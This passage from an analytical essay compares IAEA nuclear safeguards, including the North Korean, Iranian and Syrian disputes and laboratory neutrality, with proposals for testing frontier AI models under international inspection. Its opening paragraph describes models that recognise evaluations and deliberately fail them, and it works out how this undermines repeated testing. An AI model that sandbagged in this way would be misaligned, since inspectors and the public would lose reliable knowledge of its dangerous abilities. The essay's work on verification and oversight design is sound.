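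Repeating a test does much less to rule out an ability if the model may recognise tests. Suppose that one in five models with the ability recognises every test and deliberately fails it, while the other four succeed in 75 per cent of tests. A single test still reveals the ability 60 per cent of the time. But if the model initially had a 50 per cent chance of having the ability, that chance is still 17 per cent after five failures. It would be 1 per cent if each test had an independent 60 per cent chance of revealing the ability. More tests of the same kind will barely lower the 17 per cent. The evaluators would need a method that also works on models that recognise the test, such as training on worked examples.

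Swipes can also all fail together if the state has scrubbed or rebuilt the whole site. At Parchin, satellite images showed the renovation, so the agency knew not to put much weight on how little the swipes contained. An inspectorate for AI would need a comparable way to learn that a developer had prepared its model for the test. The training records that Shavit proposed could reveal undeclared extra training. They would not reveal that the model had learned to recognise tests during its declared training, which the developer might not know either.

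## How disputed results have been settled

A chemist who finds a particle of highly enriched uranium on a coded swipe can't accuse anyone, because he doesn't know whose facility the swipe came from. He reports the particle's isotopic composition and the measurement uncertainty, and other people decide what the result means.

The agency's evaluation group for each state compares the laboratories' results with the state's declarations, inspectors' observations, satellite images and any other information the agency has. If something doesn't fit, the agency asks the state for an explanation and tries to test it. The director general reports unresolved problems to the agency's board of 35 member states, which decides whether the state has broken its agreement. The agency can't act on such a finding itself (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). It informs its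 members and the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

### Plutonium in North Korea

North Korea's safeguards agreement came into force on 10 April 1992, and on 4 May the country sent the agency its first list of nuclear material. It declared that it had separated plutonium from spent reactor fuel only once, in 1990. According to a United Nations account, it showed inspectors less than 100 grams of plutonium. That is too little for even a crude bomb, according to *North Korean plutonium production*.

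Inspectors took samples of the plutonium and of the liquid waste from its separation, and by July the results no longer matched the declaration. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the plutonium did not match the declared history of the fuel, nor did it match the waste. Separation always leaves a little plutonium in the waste, and this should have had the same mix of isotopes as the separated plutonium if both had come from the same batch of fuel.

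Analysts can also work out when a state separated plutonium, much as they date a uranium particle. Separation removes americium-241, which then builds up again as plutonium-241 decays with a half-life of about 14 years. One year after separation there are about 5 atoms of americium-241 for every 100 of plutonium-241, after two years about 10, and after three years about 16. Samples taken in mid-1992 from a single separation in 1990 should therefore all have a ratio near 10 per cent. Ratios of 5 and 16 per cent would point to separations in 1991 and 1989. But a mixture of equal amounts from those two batches would also have a ratio of about 10 per cent, so one sample isn't enough to tell it from plutonium separated in 1990.

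The agency suspected that North Korea had separated plutonium several times and declared only part of it. Waste from any undeclared separations could have shown how much plutonium they produced. The agency asked to visit two sites at the Nyongbyon nuclear centre that it believed held such waste. One was a one-storey building under military control. Agency officials had seen it briefly in September 1992, and later information indicated that it also had a floor below ground.

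North Korea refused access to the sites, saying that they were military and that the IAEA had relied on information from a third party. The agency answered that its own sample analyses had cast doubt on North Korea's declaration, so it could not ignore what it knew about the sites. The samples therefore gave the agency its own reason to follow up other countries' intelligence.

On 12 March 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the non-proliferation treaty and accused agency officials of joining a hostile country's plot. On 1 April the board found North Korea in non-compliance. The agency still could not tell whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

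The fuel in the reactor could still provide evidence. The reactor had started in 1986, so by 1994 its original rods would contain the waste products of about eight years' operation. If North Korea had secretly replaced the fuel in 1989, the rods would contain only about five years' worth. Inspectors wanted to choose rods and set them aside for measurement. In May 1994, North Korea unloaded the reactor without letting them do so, and Hans Blix, then the director general, reported that they had been unable to take samples properly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. May Lose Track of Korea Plutonium* (1994). Within days the rods were so mixed up that no one could work out where each had been. North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006, and the agency has never established how much plutonium the country had separated before 1992.

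### Imported centrifuges in Iran

In 2003, swipe samples from a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz in Iran revealed particles of highly enriched uranium, which Iran had not declared. Iran said that it had bought used centrifuge parts abroad and that the particles had come with them. The agency found more particles at Kalaye Electric, a workshop in Tehran, even though Iran had refurbished it before letting inspectors take swipes that August.

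The explanation that the contamination came from imported parts was plausible, but Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, reported in February 2004 that some of the evidence did not fit. Parts made in Iran carried mostly low-enriched uranium, while imported parts carried both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. If all the contamination had come from the imported parts, the two sets of parts should have carried more similar mixtures. Particles of about 36 per cent uranium-235 came almost entirely from one room at Kalaye, and the imported parts had only negligible traces of them.

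More swipes from Iran could not settle where the particles had come from, because even a perfect measurement of a particle does not show who made it. The agency needed samples from the supplier for comparison. Iran's centrifuge parts had come through the network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who had helped build his country's enrichment programme and later sold its technology. In May 2005, Pakistan sent centrifuge components to the agency, which took swipes from them.

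ElBaradei reported in September 2005 that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of where most of the highly enriched uranium had come from. They did not explain all the contamination, particularly the low-enriched uranium. The agency had waited nearly two years for Pakistan to send the components. Pakistan is not a party to the non-proliferation treaty and had no obligation to send them, and it had good reason to keep the details of its enrichment programme secret.

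The comparison supported Iran's account of the particles, but later the same month the board found Iran in non-compliance because it had hidden other nuclear work from the agency for many years.

### Uranium at Dair Alzour

Israel bombed a building at Dair Alzour, in eastern Syria, in September 2007. Syria cleared the ruins and put up a new building on the site. Inspectors visited in June 2008, and their swipe samples contained a significant number of particles of chemically processed natural uranium. Syria said the uranium had come from the Israeli bombs.

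The laboratories could test whether bombs had left the particles without going back to the site. Uranium munitions are normally made of depleted uranium, which has about 0.2 per cent uranium-235, compared with 0.72 per cent in natural uranium. SIPRI, a Swedish institute that studies arms control, lists other properties analysts use to trace nuclear material, including the size and shape of particles and minor constituents such as lead. ElBaradei reported in February 2009 that the particles' isotopes, chemical composition and shape were all inconsistent with munitions, so there was a low probability that bombs had left them.

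Ruling out the munitions did not establish what had stood on the site. Syria did not let inspectors return or sample the debris it had carted away. In May 2011 the agency concluded from all the information it had that the building was "very likely" a nuclear reactor, an assessment the IAEA (2025) repeated. The board found Syria in non-compliance in June 2011, but Syria still did not give the agency full answers.

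Progress on the dispute resumed in 2024, when inspectors took samples at three other locations that they suspected had served the reactor. At one, they found a significant number of natural uranium particles, according to Arms Control Today's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025). Some were consistent with the conversion of uranium ore concentrate, the agency's spokesman said in the Associated Press' *UN watchdog finds uranium traces at suspected Syrian former nuclear site*. In its September 2025 report, the agency drew no conclusion about what the particles meant. Syria's new government, which took power after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024, said it had no information that could explain them, according to L'Orient Today. But it let inspectors return for more samples, and the IAEA also planned to read documents and talk to people who had been involved.

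On 17 July 2026, Syria's new government wrote to the IAEA about an undeclared site, according to Ynet's *73 tons of uranium revealed at secret nuclear site in Syria*. Inspectors went there in August and found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal, including 55 tonnes in fuel rods. Excavation at Dair Alzour had uncovered what the agency called cooling infrastructure "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", as quoted in Hürriyet Daily News' *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*. The agency declared its questions resolved on 1 September, while some environmental sample results were still pending. On 9 September, the board unanimously ended its investigation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe* (2026).

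Access and a letter settled the case after 18 years, which the swipe samples alone could not do. The samples had still helped by ruling out Syria's explanation early and keeping the case open until a government willing to talk came to power.

It remains unclear where the uranium came from and what Assad's government wanted the reactor for. In *Syria*, the British statement to the board, Farrey (2026) asks for further information on the uranium's origin. If the agency still has particles from 2008, its laboratories could compare them with the fuel rods. Rafael Grossi, the current director general, said the reactor was of a type that could quickly produce material for weapons, but that the government's intentions "cannot be judged", according to Reuters' *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says*.

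### The particles at Fordow

Iran's underground plant at Fordow began making uranium enriched to 60 per cent in November 2022. The IAEA's *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2023) reports that on 21 January 2023 inspectors found that Iran had connected two groups of centrifuges there in a way substantially different from what it had declared. The next day they took swipe samples at the point where the plant samples its product. The laboratories found particles of up to 83.7 per cent uranium-235, not far below the roughly 90 per cent that weapon designers prefer.

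On 20 February, Iran replied that "unintended fluctuations" might have occurred when it started the process or when it replaced the cylinder that supplies the gas. This is physically possible because, when less gas flows into a group of centrifuges, the gas already inside stays there longer and becomes more enriched.

The IAEA tested the explanation of a brief fluctuation by sampling the cylinder that had collected the plant's product since November. The contents were still enriched to no more than 60 per cent. If the cylinder had held 20 kg at 60 per cent, adding 1 kg at 83.7 per cent would have raised the average to 61.1 per cent, a difference a laboratory could easily measure. A brief fluctuation would have left a few particles on the equipment without measurably changing the cylinder's contents, which is what the inspectors found.

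But Iran could also have collected the more highly enriched uranium in a different cylinder and taken it away. The agency therefore compared Iran's operating records with its own data. On 30 March it wrote that the information was "not inconsistent" with Iran's explanation and that it had no further questions at that stage. It had found no sign that Iran had collected uranium enriched above 60 per cent, but it said only the yearly check of the plant's whole inventory could confirm that nothing was missing. Inspectors carried out this check in the spring, and the agency was still evaluating the results when it reported to the board at the end of May.

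"Not inconsistent" means only that the agency looked for a contradiction in the explanation and found none. It could say little more about an accident that nobody had recorded as it happened. Still, the matter took only a little over two months from the first swipe to the letter, because inspectors already had regular access to the plant and could go to the right cylinder within days.

They no longer have that access. American aircraft bombed Fordow in June 2025, and by November the agency had not verified anything at the attacked sites, according to the IAEA (2025).

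### Measurement and meaning

None of these disputes was mainly about whether the laboratories had measured correctly. Iran offered an explanation for the 83.7 per cent particles rather than denying they existed, and Syria did the same for the uranium at Dair Alzour. When two parties disagree about a measurement, they can have another laboratory measure the archived part of the sample and check whether the difference is larger than chance would produce. Retesting would not have helped in Syria, because a third or fourth laboratory would have found the same natural uranium.

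The agency could test a state's explanation of a result if it could check the explanation against evidence the state did not control. If Syria's explanation was right, the uranium on the cloths would be depleted, and the cloths were already in Vienna, where Syria could not alter them. If Iran's first explanation was right, parts in Pakistan would carry similar particles. North Korea said it had separated plutonium only once, but it controlled the basement waste and reactor fuel needed to check that claim.

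Some of these disputes continue even after everyone accepts where the particles came from. The agency found particles of depleted uranium at an Iranian site it calls Marivan, and in 2023 Iran gave a possible explanation for them. According to the IAEA (2025), the agency then stopped treating the particles as an open question. But it kept its assessment that Iran had carried out explosive experiments there in preparation for using neutron detectors. Such experiments suggest work on a weapon.

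According to the IAEA (2024), Iran had given no technically credible explanation by June 2024 for uranium particles found at two other places, Varamin and Turquzabad. In September 2026, the agency announced success in Syria and, on the same day, reported no progress in Iran (Murphy, 2026). Better measurements would make little difference there, because the agency wants to know where the uranium and the contaminated equipment are now, and Iran has not told it.

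### Explanations for an unwelcome AI result

We can only infer from these cases how a dispute over an AI model would go. Suppose inspectors report that a rival's model solved 60 per cent of 200 pathogen-design problems, and the developer says the model has no such ability.

The developer might say that its model had memorised the answers because the questions had leaked into its training data. Inspectors would then record the model's hash and write 200 new questions of the same kind, which the model could not have seen. If the score fell from 60 to 40 per cent, the drop would be about four standard errors, too large to be chance. But the new questions might be harder. Inspectors could check by giving both sets to another country's model whose training ended before anyone wrote the first set. If this model scored the same on both, the questions were probably about equally hard, and the developer's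 explanation would be much more plausible. The second model would serve the same purpose as Pakistan's centrifuge parts, and its owner would have to agree to lend it.

The developer could also let inspectors search the training data for the test questions. A search finds exact copies easily but can miss translations and paraphrases. Even proof that the questions had leaked would not always settle what the score means, because a model that has memorised a working recipe for a pathogen can still pass it on to a user.

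Another possible explanation is a faulty test harness. The scoring program might have accepted wrong answers, or the test machine might have contained a file with the solutions. Inspectors could find evidence of either fault in the logs if these recorded every instruction, answer, tool use and score. An outside expert could regrade the answers without rerunning the model. If the model had opened a solutions file, the logs would include the time it did so, and inspectors could then remove the file and repeat the affected tasks.

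The developer might instead claim that inspectors had tested the wrong version, such as an early one from training or one without the filters that protect ordinary users. Hashes of the weights, the harness and any adapters, taken on the day of the test, would show what the inspectors had used. If the version was wrong, inspectors could test the right one. Without those hashes, the claim would be almost impossible to check a year later, since the developer might have replaced the model several times by then.

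Finally, the developer might call the result a fluke, much as Iran spoke of fluctuations. The developer would be most tempted to do so if the model had given only one dangerous answer in 3,000 attempts. Another 3,000 attempts would not settle the dispute, because even if the true rate were one in 3,000, there would be a 37 per cent chance of seeing no dangerous answers.

Inspectors could test this explanation more quickly if they had the model's weights. They could run the logged question and answer through the model and read off the probability it gives to each token in the answer. If every token was reasonably likely, the answer was probably genuine. If several had a probability of one in a billion, the inspectors would have to suspect that the log was false, or that it left out an instruction that had made the answer more likely.

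### A sealed copy of the model

Most of these checks require the same model that the inspectors first tested. An AI company can delete or change a model much more easily than North Korea could unload a reactor, and it may do so for ordinary reasons. Inspectors would therefore need a sealed copy made on the day of the test.

Nuclear laboratories keep part of a dissolved swipe for the same purpose. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by giving an inspected state the right to keep a portion of every sample, so it doesn't have to rely on the inspectors' word. A copy of an AI model has an advantage over both kinds of sample because repeat tests don't use it up.

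The copy would have to include the harness, the filters and the exact software, because the weights alone would not reproduce the result. Even then, the answers might differ because of the model's randomness and small rounding differences between chips. The two sides would have to compare success rates rather than individual answers.

Both the logs and the copy of the model are needed. The logs show what happened in the first test, including any mistakes the inspectors made, and the copy lets someone check that the logs weren't forged. The log also has to include every attempt. An evaluator who ran 10,000 attempts and kept only the worst 100 could make a fairly safe model look dangerous, and each of those 100 answers would pass the probability check. To prevent later editing, both sides could sign a hash of the complete log as soon as the test ended.

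The developer would also need the right to a repeat test, or it could not clear itself if the first result was wrong. The two sides should agree on the number of repeats in advance and count all the results, including the first. Otherwise, the developer could demand several repeats and keep the best result. A model dangerous enough to fail a test four times out of five would have a 67 per cent chance of passing at least once in five repeats.

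A sealed copy can settle disputes only about the model it contains. If inspectors suspect that a developer has a second, more capable model, they cannot use the sealed copy to check, just as the IAEA could not check its suspicions at Nyongbyon without access to the building.

### The risk of keeping the weights

An archived uranium sample is of little use to a thief, but anyone who steals an archived frontier model and can decrypt it has the whole model. An archive of several countries' best models would be a very attractive target for intelligence services, including those of the countries that set it up.

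Keeping each copy at its developer's site would not by itself reduce the expected number of models stolen. If ten sites each had a 1 per cent chance of a theft in a given year, there would be nearly a 10 per cent chance of losing at least one model. A single archive with the same 1 per cent chance would have thefts less often, but one theft might take all ten models. Either way, the average loss would be one model every ten years. The single archive would probably have better guards, but also much more determined thieves. A rival state would have a simpler reason to prefer keeping the copy at the developer's site, which is that its weights would never have to leave the country.

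Encryption would help, since a stolen file is useless without its key, but deciding who holds the key is difficult. A developer that held it alone could prevent a repeat test by refusing to hand it over or claiming to have lost it. If only the inspectors held it, the developer would have to trust them with its most valuable secret.

Cryptographers can divide a key among several holders. In one method, the key is the point where a straight line crosses the vertical axis of a graph, and each holder gets a different point on the line. A holder with only one point cannot work out where the line crosses, because lines in every direction pass through that point, but any two points determine the line. The developer, the inspectorate and a third country could each hold one point. Any two of them could then open the copy, so the developer alone could not block a repeat test.

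This would worry the developer's government, because the inspectorate and the third country could also open the copy without its consent. Requiring all three points would protect the weights better but would give every holder a veto. Physical seals could reduce the conflict a little. If the copy stayed on the developer's site, sealed by both sides, as Johnson and Ehinger recommend for sensitive plant designs, the inspectorate and the third country could not reach it secretly. Everyone would also know if the developer broke the seals or destroyed the copy. The board could treat that as refusing an inspection, but it still would not have the evidence.

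Deleting copies after a fixed time would also limit the risk. A frontier model loses much of its commercial value within a year or two, as better ones replace it. A short retention period would have been long enough for the dispute over Fordow, barely long enough for the centrifuge parts, and far too short for Dair Alzour. But an old model can still do harm when it is no longer the best. In a dispute over whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, the model that inspectors most need to keep may also be the one that would do the most damage if stolen.

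## Who runs the laboratories and what makes them neutral

Before a government lets outsiders hold part of the key to its best AI model, it will want to know who employs them. IAEA staff run the Seibersdorf laboratories that measure nuclear samples, while governments that often distrust each other run most of the laboratories that analyse swipe samples.

### International staff and rival governments

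The IAEA's statute forbids its staff to take instructions from any government, but an analyst may still have private loyalties or hope for a government job at home when their contract ends. States can also object to individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran barred several of the agency's most experienced inspectors. A state has less influence over who analyses its samples, because the agency's staff choose the laboratories.

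The outside laboratories are not neutral in the same sense. AWE Aldermaston makes British warheads, and Savannah River stands on a site that produced plutonium for American ones. The agency uses such laboratories partly because they have the equipment, and because people who have spent their careers handling weapons material know what its traces look like. UKNNL's *The United Kingdom Support Programme to IAEA Safeguards* lists the methods AWE provides for swipes, including the fission-track method, a large SIMS instrument and an electron microscope that can identify the elements in a particle.

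A government can tolerate a rival's weapons laboratory analysing swipes because a second laboratory also analyses them, so the rival's laboratory can't decide a case alone. This protection is weaker when the two laboratories belong to governments friendly to each other. Ten of the thirteen states with network laboratories in mid-2025 are NATO members or American allies in the Pacific. If the agency picked two of the thirteen states at random for each swipe, both would come from this group 58 per cent of the time. Iran might not be much reassured if a French laboratory confirmed an American result. The agency could always include a laboratory from Brazil, China or Russia, but laboratories in those three countries would then have to do about half of the outside work. A government trying to trace the matching swipe would also have far fewer places to look.

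### Why Seibersdorf needs the network

Member states paid most of the €80 million spent to rebuild the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, where the agency had measured nuclear material since the 1970s. According to the IAEA, the project let the laboratories handle more samples, made their methods more sensitive and added space to train inspectors and staff from national laboratories.

The money also gave the agency some independence, because with its own laboratory it can accuse a state of removing uranium from its drums without relying on another government's measurements. The agency needs good laboratories of its own to judge the outside ones. If a Russian and an American laboratory disagreed and the agency couldn't measure the sample in its own laboratory, it would have to ask a third government to do it.

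Seibersdorf, however, can analyse at most a fifth of the environmental swipe samples. In 2024, that would have been about 127 of 633, leaving more than 500 for the outside laboratories.

The outside laboratories are also struggling to keep up. In 2024, Balsley and colleagues reported that environmental samples took on average a month longer to process than in 2019, mainly because these laboratories could not work any faster. At 633 samples a year, an extra month means about 53 more samples are waiting or under analysis at any time.

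The agency can still get urgent results quickly. In 2023, Iran was explaining the Fordow particles less than a month after inspectors took the swipes. The delay presumably affects routine samples. But inspectors may first learn of undeclared work from a routine sample, and a month gives a state more time to clean up.

A new laboratory usually takes two to five years to qualify, so one that started in 2026 would begin regular work between 2028 and 2031. The network had 25 outside laboratories when Balsley and colleagues wrote and 26 by mid-2025. The IAEA particularly wants more laboratories to do bulk analysis and analyze uranium particles. In January 2026, it still listed capacity for environmental samples among its most urgent needs for outside help, along with the timely replacement of important instruments.

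### Who pays

All members contribute to the agency's regular budget, which covers core work such as inspections. According to the IAEA, improvements increasingly depend on voluntary contributions of money, equipment and staff. The agency's plan for 2022–2023 lists €69.1 million of verification work that the regular budget did not fund, up from €45.7 million in 2018–2019. The IAEA says this total excludes help that is hard to price, such as access to a nuclear plant for training.

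Much of the voluntary help comes through national support programmes. According to the IAEA, 23 states and the European Commission had one in mid-2025, and together they were working on 281 tasks. The agency proposes a task and each government decides whether to accept it. Britain, for example, compares each proposal with its own capabilities and priorities. Donors therefore can't tell the agency what to do, but they have a lot of influence over which of its needs get met.

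The British programme was worth more than £5 million over the three years to March 2024. Besides analysing samples at two laboratories, Britain trained inspectors, helped pay for satellite images and provided three experts to work inside the agency at no cost to it. It also ran two centres that collect published information on other countries' industry, nuclear research and politics. A state under inspection might object to these centres more than to the laboratories, because the people who write a country's profile know which country it is and have to decide what to include.

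In August 2026, the British government gave UKNNL a new contract worth £10.5 million over three and a half years. The contract also covers advice to British ministries, so the sum is not directly comparable with the earlier one. UKNNL (2026) says the programme "supports UK influence on the global stage". A month earlier, UKNNL's *Recognised on the World Stage* (2026) had described the work of the British laboratories as "an independent forensic service for the nuclear world". Both descriptions could be accurate, because a country can gain influence by being useful and honest. But a government that already distrusted Britain would cite the first as a reason to doubt the laboratories' neutrality.

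Experts on loan from governments have caused serious trouble before. In the 1990s, a United Nations commission, UNSCOM, searched for Iraq's chemical and biological weapons, largely with staff borrowed from governments. In 1999, American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used the commission's work to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications, as Iraq had long alleged. The commission that replaced UNSCOM employed its inspectors directly. The IAEA does too, so it relies less on lent experts than UNSCOM did.

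China and Russia, as well as Western governments, have programmes to support the agency. Russian, American and British experts were among those who helped the agency design a model of a secret nuclear plant, which it uses to estimate how quickly a state could produce enough material for a bomb.

The agency wants steadier funding and is considering a fund that could accept money from private companies. The fund would need strict rules about who could donate, because nuclear companies run many of the plants the agency inspects.

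### Complaints of bias

States that receive an unwelcome finding often accuse the agency of working for their enemies, as North Korea did in 1993. Iran made a similar accusation in 2025. On 12 June 2025, the day before Israel attacked Iran, the agency's board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. China and Russia were among the three that voted against.

During the war, Grossi said in television interviews that the agency had no proof of a systematic Iranian effort to build a weapon. A spokesman for Iran's foreign ministry replied that the statement came too late. He said the report Grossi gave the board before the vote was biased, and accused Grossi of making the agency a partner in the war.

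Grossi's statement was consistent with the report, because a state can break its agreement by hiding nuclear material without building a weapon. But the board's decision was political as well as technical, and a careful report could not prevent other governments from using that decision in ways Iran had reason to fear.

A year later, the board was much more favourable to the agency. In its resolution of 10 June 2026 (IAEA, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement*, 2026), it commended the agency's "professional, independent and impartial efforts" in Iran. This praise is weak evidence of neutrality, because the states that supported the resolution wanted the agency to keep pressing Iran.

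The agency also has internal rules meant to keep it impartial. Its auditors check whether Seibersdorf meets an international standard for quality management, though a laboratory could follow all its written procedures and still treat two countries differently. A newer method for planning inspections addresses this more directly. For each state, the agency estimates how long it would take to get material for a bomb by each route, and it concentrates on the shortest routes and the most sensitive material. Two states with the same nuclear plants and the same type of agreement should therefore get similar scrutiny. But by mid-2025 the agency had applied the method only to 45 states for which it had already drawn the broader conclusion that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, and Iran was not among them.

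These accusations concerned the agency's leaders, sources and board more than its chemists. This may be because coded samples and duplicate analysis make the measurements hard to attack, or because a government can win more support by accusing an official of helping its enemies than by disputing an isotope ratio. A state that distrusts the agency can also stop cooperating. In March 2026, Grossi told the board that Iran had still not provided reports and access that its agreement required (IAEA (2026)).

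### Options for testing AI models

An AI inspectorate could have its own laboratory, like the IAEA's at Seibersdorf, or use national institutes, as the IAEA does for most swipe samples. Governments could also rely on private auditors or on evaluators who work inside the AI companies. The ratings below are inferences from the nuclear system and current AI testing.

| Who tests | Independence | Expertise | Computing power | Access | Speed |
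|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New international laboratory | High if many states pay and none can choose the staff | Would have to recruit it | Would have to buy it | Set by treaty | Years to set up |
| National AI institutes | Each answers to its own government | Strong in some members | Varies by member | Best for models made at home | Already exist |
| Private auditors | Weak if the company pays and chooses | Strong but scarce | Rented, or the company's | Set by contract | Weeks or months per audit |
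| Evaluators inside companies | Depends on who employs them | Strong but scarce | The company's | Potentially the deepest | Days |

An international laboratory would probably have more trouble hiring staff than getting computers. The companies that make frontier models compete for the same people and can pay them far more. The IAEA already says it needs help attracting recruits from technology and other fields outside safeguards. It also has to train the people it hires. Its introductory course for inspectors lasts six months, and only 11 people completed the latest one.

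Running a model costs much less than training one. Suppose a two-terabyte model needs 32 chips, and each chip rents for $3 an hour. Running one copy would cost about $69,000 a month, and running 50 at once about $3.5 million. In 2024, Belfield expected frontier training runs to cost billions of dollars soon. An inspectorate could therefore afford to test frontier models thoroughly even if it could never train one. But renting chips from an American or Chinese cloud company would weaken its independence, so it would probably have to buy its own.

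An international laboratory could act quickly once it existed. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the chemical weapons treaty, can start a special inspection within 12 hours of notifying the state, according to *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024). But governments would first have to negotiate a treaty giving the inspectorate access to the models.

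### National institutes and China

National AI institutes could start much sooner, because the ten members of the existing network already test models together. But the network has nobody to assign tests, keep the codes and insert controls, as the IAEA does for its laboratories. A small office could do this if both sides trusted it.

China is not a member of this network. Belfield noted in 2024 that China had committed to setting up its own AI safety institute. If China took part in the joint tests, at least one tester would have no reason to protect American companies.

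But if every model needed one tester from each side and China had only one qualified institute, that institute would take part in every test, and anyone who wanted to influence the Chinese tester would know which institute to target. Keeping assignments secret requires several qualified laboratories on each side. China has enough universities and research institutes to supply them, but the Chinese government might have influence over all of them.

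The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, which is a much smaller step than testing models together. On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios. The next exchange is due by November. One country could use such a channel to warn the other about a dangerous model, but the other couldn't use it to check the warning.

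Nuclear safeguards give some reason to think that technical cooperation can survive bad relations. China and Russia still had laboratories in the IAEA's network in mid-2025. In the year to June 2025, the agency also renewed its partnership with a Russian research centre, more than two years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. But a joint test of frontier models would require countries to reveal their most valuable secrets, which China and Russia did not have to do in the IAEA's network.

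### Private auditors

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that private auditors, commercial and non-profit, use confidential information to check AI companies' safety and security claims. They argue that governments may lack the expertise and agility to do all this themselves. Many of the co-authors work for organisations, including AVERI, that already test AI models or could do audits, so they know the work well but also have an interest in expanding it.

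Brundage and colleagues divide audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At level 4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced companies. They think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

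A rival state would need something close to level 4, since it fears deception most. Having an international laboratory do the testing would only partly help. The laboratory might get better access than a private auditor, but it would still have to trust the same chips and use the same unreliable methods for detecting deliberate underperformance.

The most familiar problem with private auditors is that they have a reason to be lenient with a company they depend on for income. The energy company Enron, which collapsed in 2001, had paid its auditor tens of millions of dollars a year for accounting and consulting work. In 2002, the United States created a board to oversee the auditors of listed companies. Brundage and colleagues want a similar body for AI, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also propose making auditors disclose their financial ties, requiring a waiting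 period before people can move between an auditor and an AI company, and standardising contracts so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors.

These rules would make an auditor more independent of the company it audits but not of its own government. An auditor in San Francisco that took no money from OpenAI would still have to obey an American court order. China would therefore have little more reason to trust it than to trust an American government institute.

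Brundage and colleagues also warn that an audit may become misleading within days or weeks because companies change their systems often. They recommend that findings expire automatically when an important assumption no longer holds, and that software continuously monitor the parts of the system that change fastest.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An evaluator who works inside the company could notice these changes as they happen. In September 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei committed to letting outside evaluators work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

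Such an evaluator could test early versions during training, as well as models that the company uses internally but never releases. She could use the company's computers and ask its engineers why something had changed. If the company switched off an important safety feature, she might find out the same day, while a laboratory that tested the model twice a year could miss it for months.

An evaluator working inside an AI company would depend on it for access and computers, and perhaps for permission to publish. After a year beside the same engineers, she might also be reluctant to embarrass them. Moving evaluators between companies would reduce that reluctance, but each would then have to learn a new system. IAEA staff at Rokkasho also work inside the plant they check, but the IAEA employs them and Japan's safeguards agreement gives them the right to be there. An evaluator admitted under a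 company's voluntary commitment could lose access if the company withdrew it.

Rival states would care most about who chose the evaluators. China has no reason to trust people selected by OpenAI, and the United States would not let Chinese officials work inside an American AI company, where they could learn how to build the next model as well as whether the current one was dangerous. An international body could employ the evaluators and limit what they could take out of the building. National institutes from both sides could then repeat selected tests on the same premises. This would combine the arrangement at Rokkasho with the IAEA's use of rival laboratories, but it would need a treaty, so it would lose the speed that makes embedded evaluators attractive.

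### The debate over an "IAEA for AI"

Critics of an "IAEA for AI" mostly discuss treaties and enforcement, but their objections also matter for laboratories, because somebody has to decide what to test for and what to do after a bad result.

Wasil agrees that an international body could provide valuable verification but doubts that governments are ready to create one. When governments founded the IAEA in 1957, everyone knew what atomic bombs had done to Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but experts still disagree about whether and when AI will threaten global security. This disagreement would affect a testing laboratory from the start. Chemists know that they are looking for uranium and plutonium, but governments would have to agree which AI abilities are dangerous before evaluators could write an official test.

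Brundage replies that governments agree on more than their rivalry suggests. Hardly anyone wants AI to escape human control or help someone make a biological weapon. An international body could check all the leading developers against a few minimum standards, which would give each country some confidence that the others were still exercising some caution. He acknowledges that such rules might cover only the worst risks. But a short list would be easier for a laboratory to work with, because the laboratory could spend several years improving a handful of tests.

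Wasil's other main objection is that inspectors depend on powerful states to act on their findings. In 2021, the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights as a member over its chemical weapons, but Russia, which supported Syria, blocked tougher measures in the UN Security Council. In 2024, the United States concluded that Russia had used chemical weapons in Ukraine, yet the OPCW did not open an official investigation. That November, the OPCW reported that laboratories had found a riot-control agent, banned as a method of warfare, in samples from a Ukrainian trench, but it had no mandate to say who had used the agent.

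Brundage largely accepts this point. He thinks an "IAEA for AI" may be necessary for some purposes but would not be sufficient. A test result could still be useful without enforcement. If evaluators found that an American model could help design a pathogen, American officials might want it fixed for their own safety, whatever the Security Council did. A result would have much less effect if the government wanted the dangerous ability, such as attacking computer networks.

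Supporters also argue that AI would be easier to monitor than nuclear technology. Brundage points out that the world has nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the most advanced chips, and one ASML, the Dutch company that makes the machines needed to produce them. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the dual-use items that nuclear exporters control.

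This is a good argument for tracking chips but a much weaker one for testing models. An inspector who has found every large data centre knows where a frontier model could be running, but she can't tell what the model can do unless its owner lets her test it.

To persuade governments to grant that access, Belfield suggests that only countries whose AI regulation has been certified by an international agency be allowed to import the most advanced chips. This could work on countries that depend on imports, but it would put little pressure on the United States, whose companies design most of these chips and whose government controls their export. China is trying to make its own chips, so the pressure on it would weaken over time. The plan might therefore bring in almost every country except the United States and China, whose models other governments most want to see tested.

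Belfield expects the agency to grow in stages, from joint evaluations to agreed standards and eventually to trial inspections of data centres, and acknowledges this could take decades. He also says the case for his plan would be much weaker if developers no longer needed huge concentrations of chips to make frontier models. The IAEA grew slowly too. It introduced swipe sampling, which it uses to look for undeclared activity, only in 1996, 39 years after its founding.
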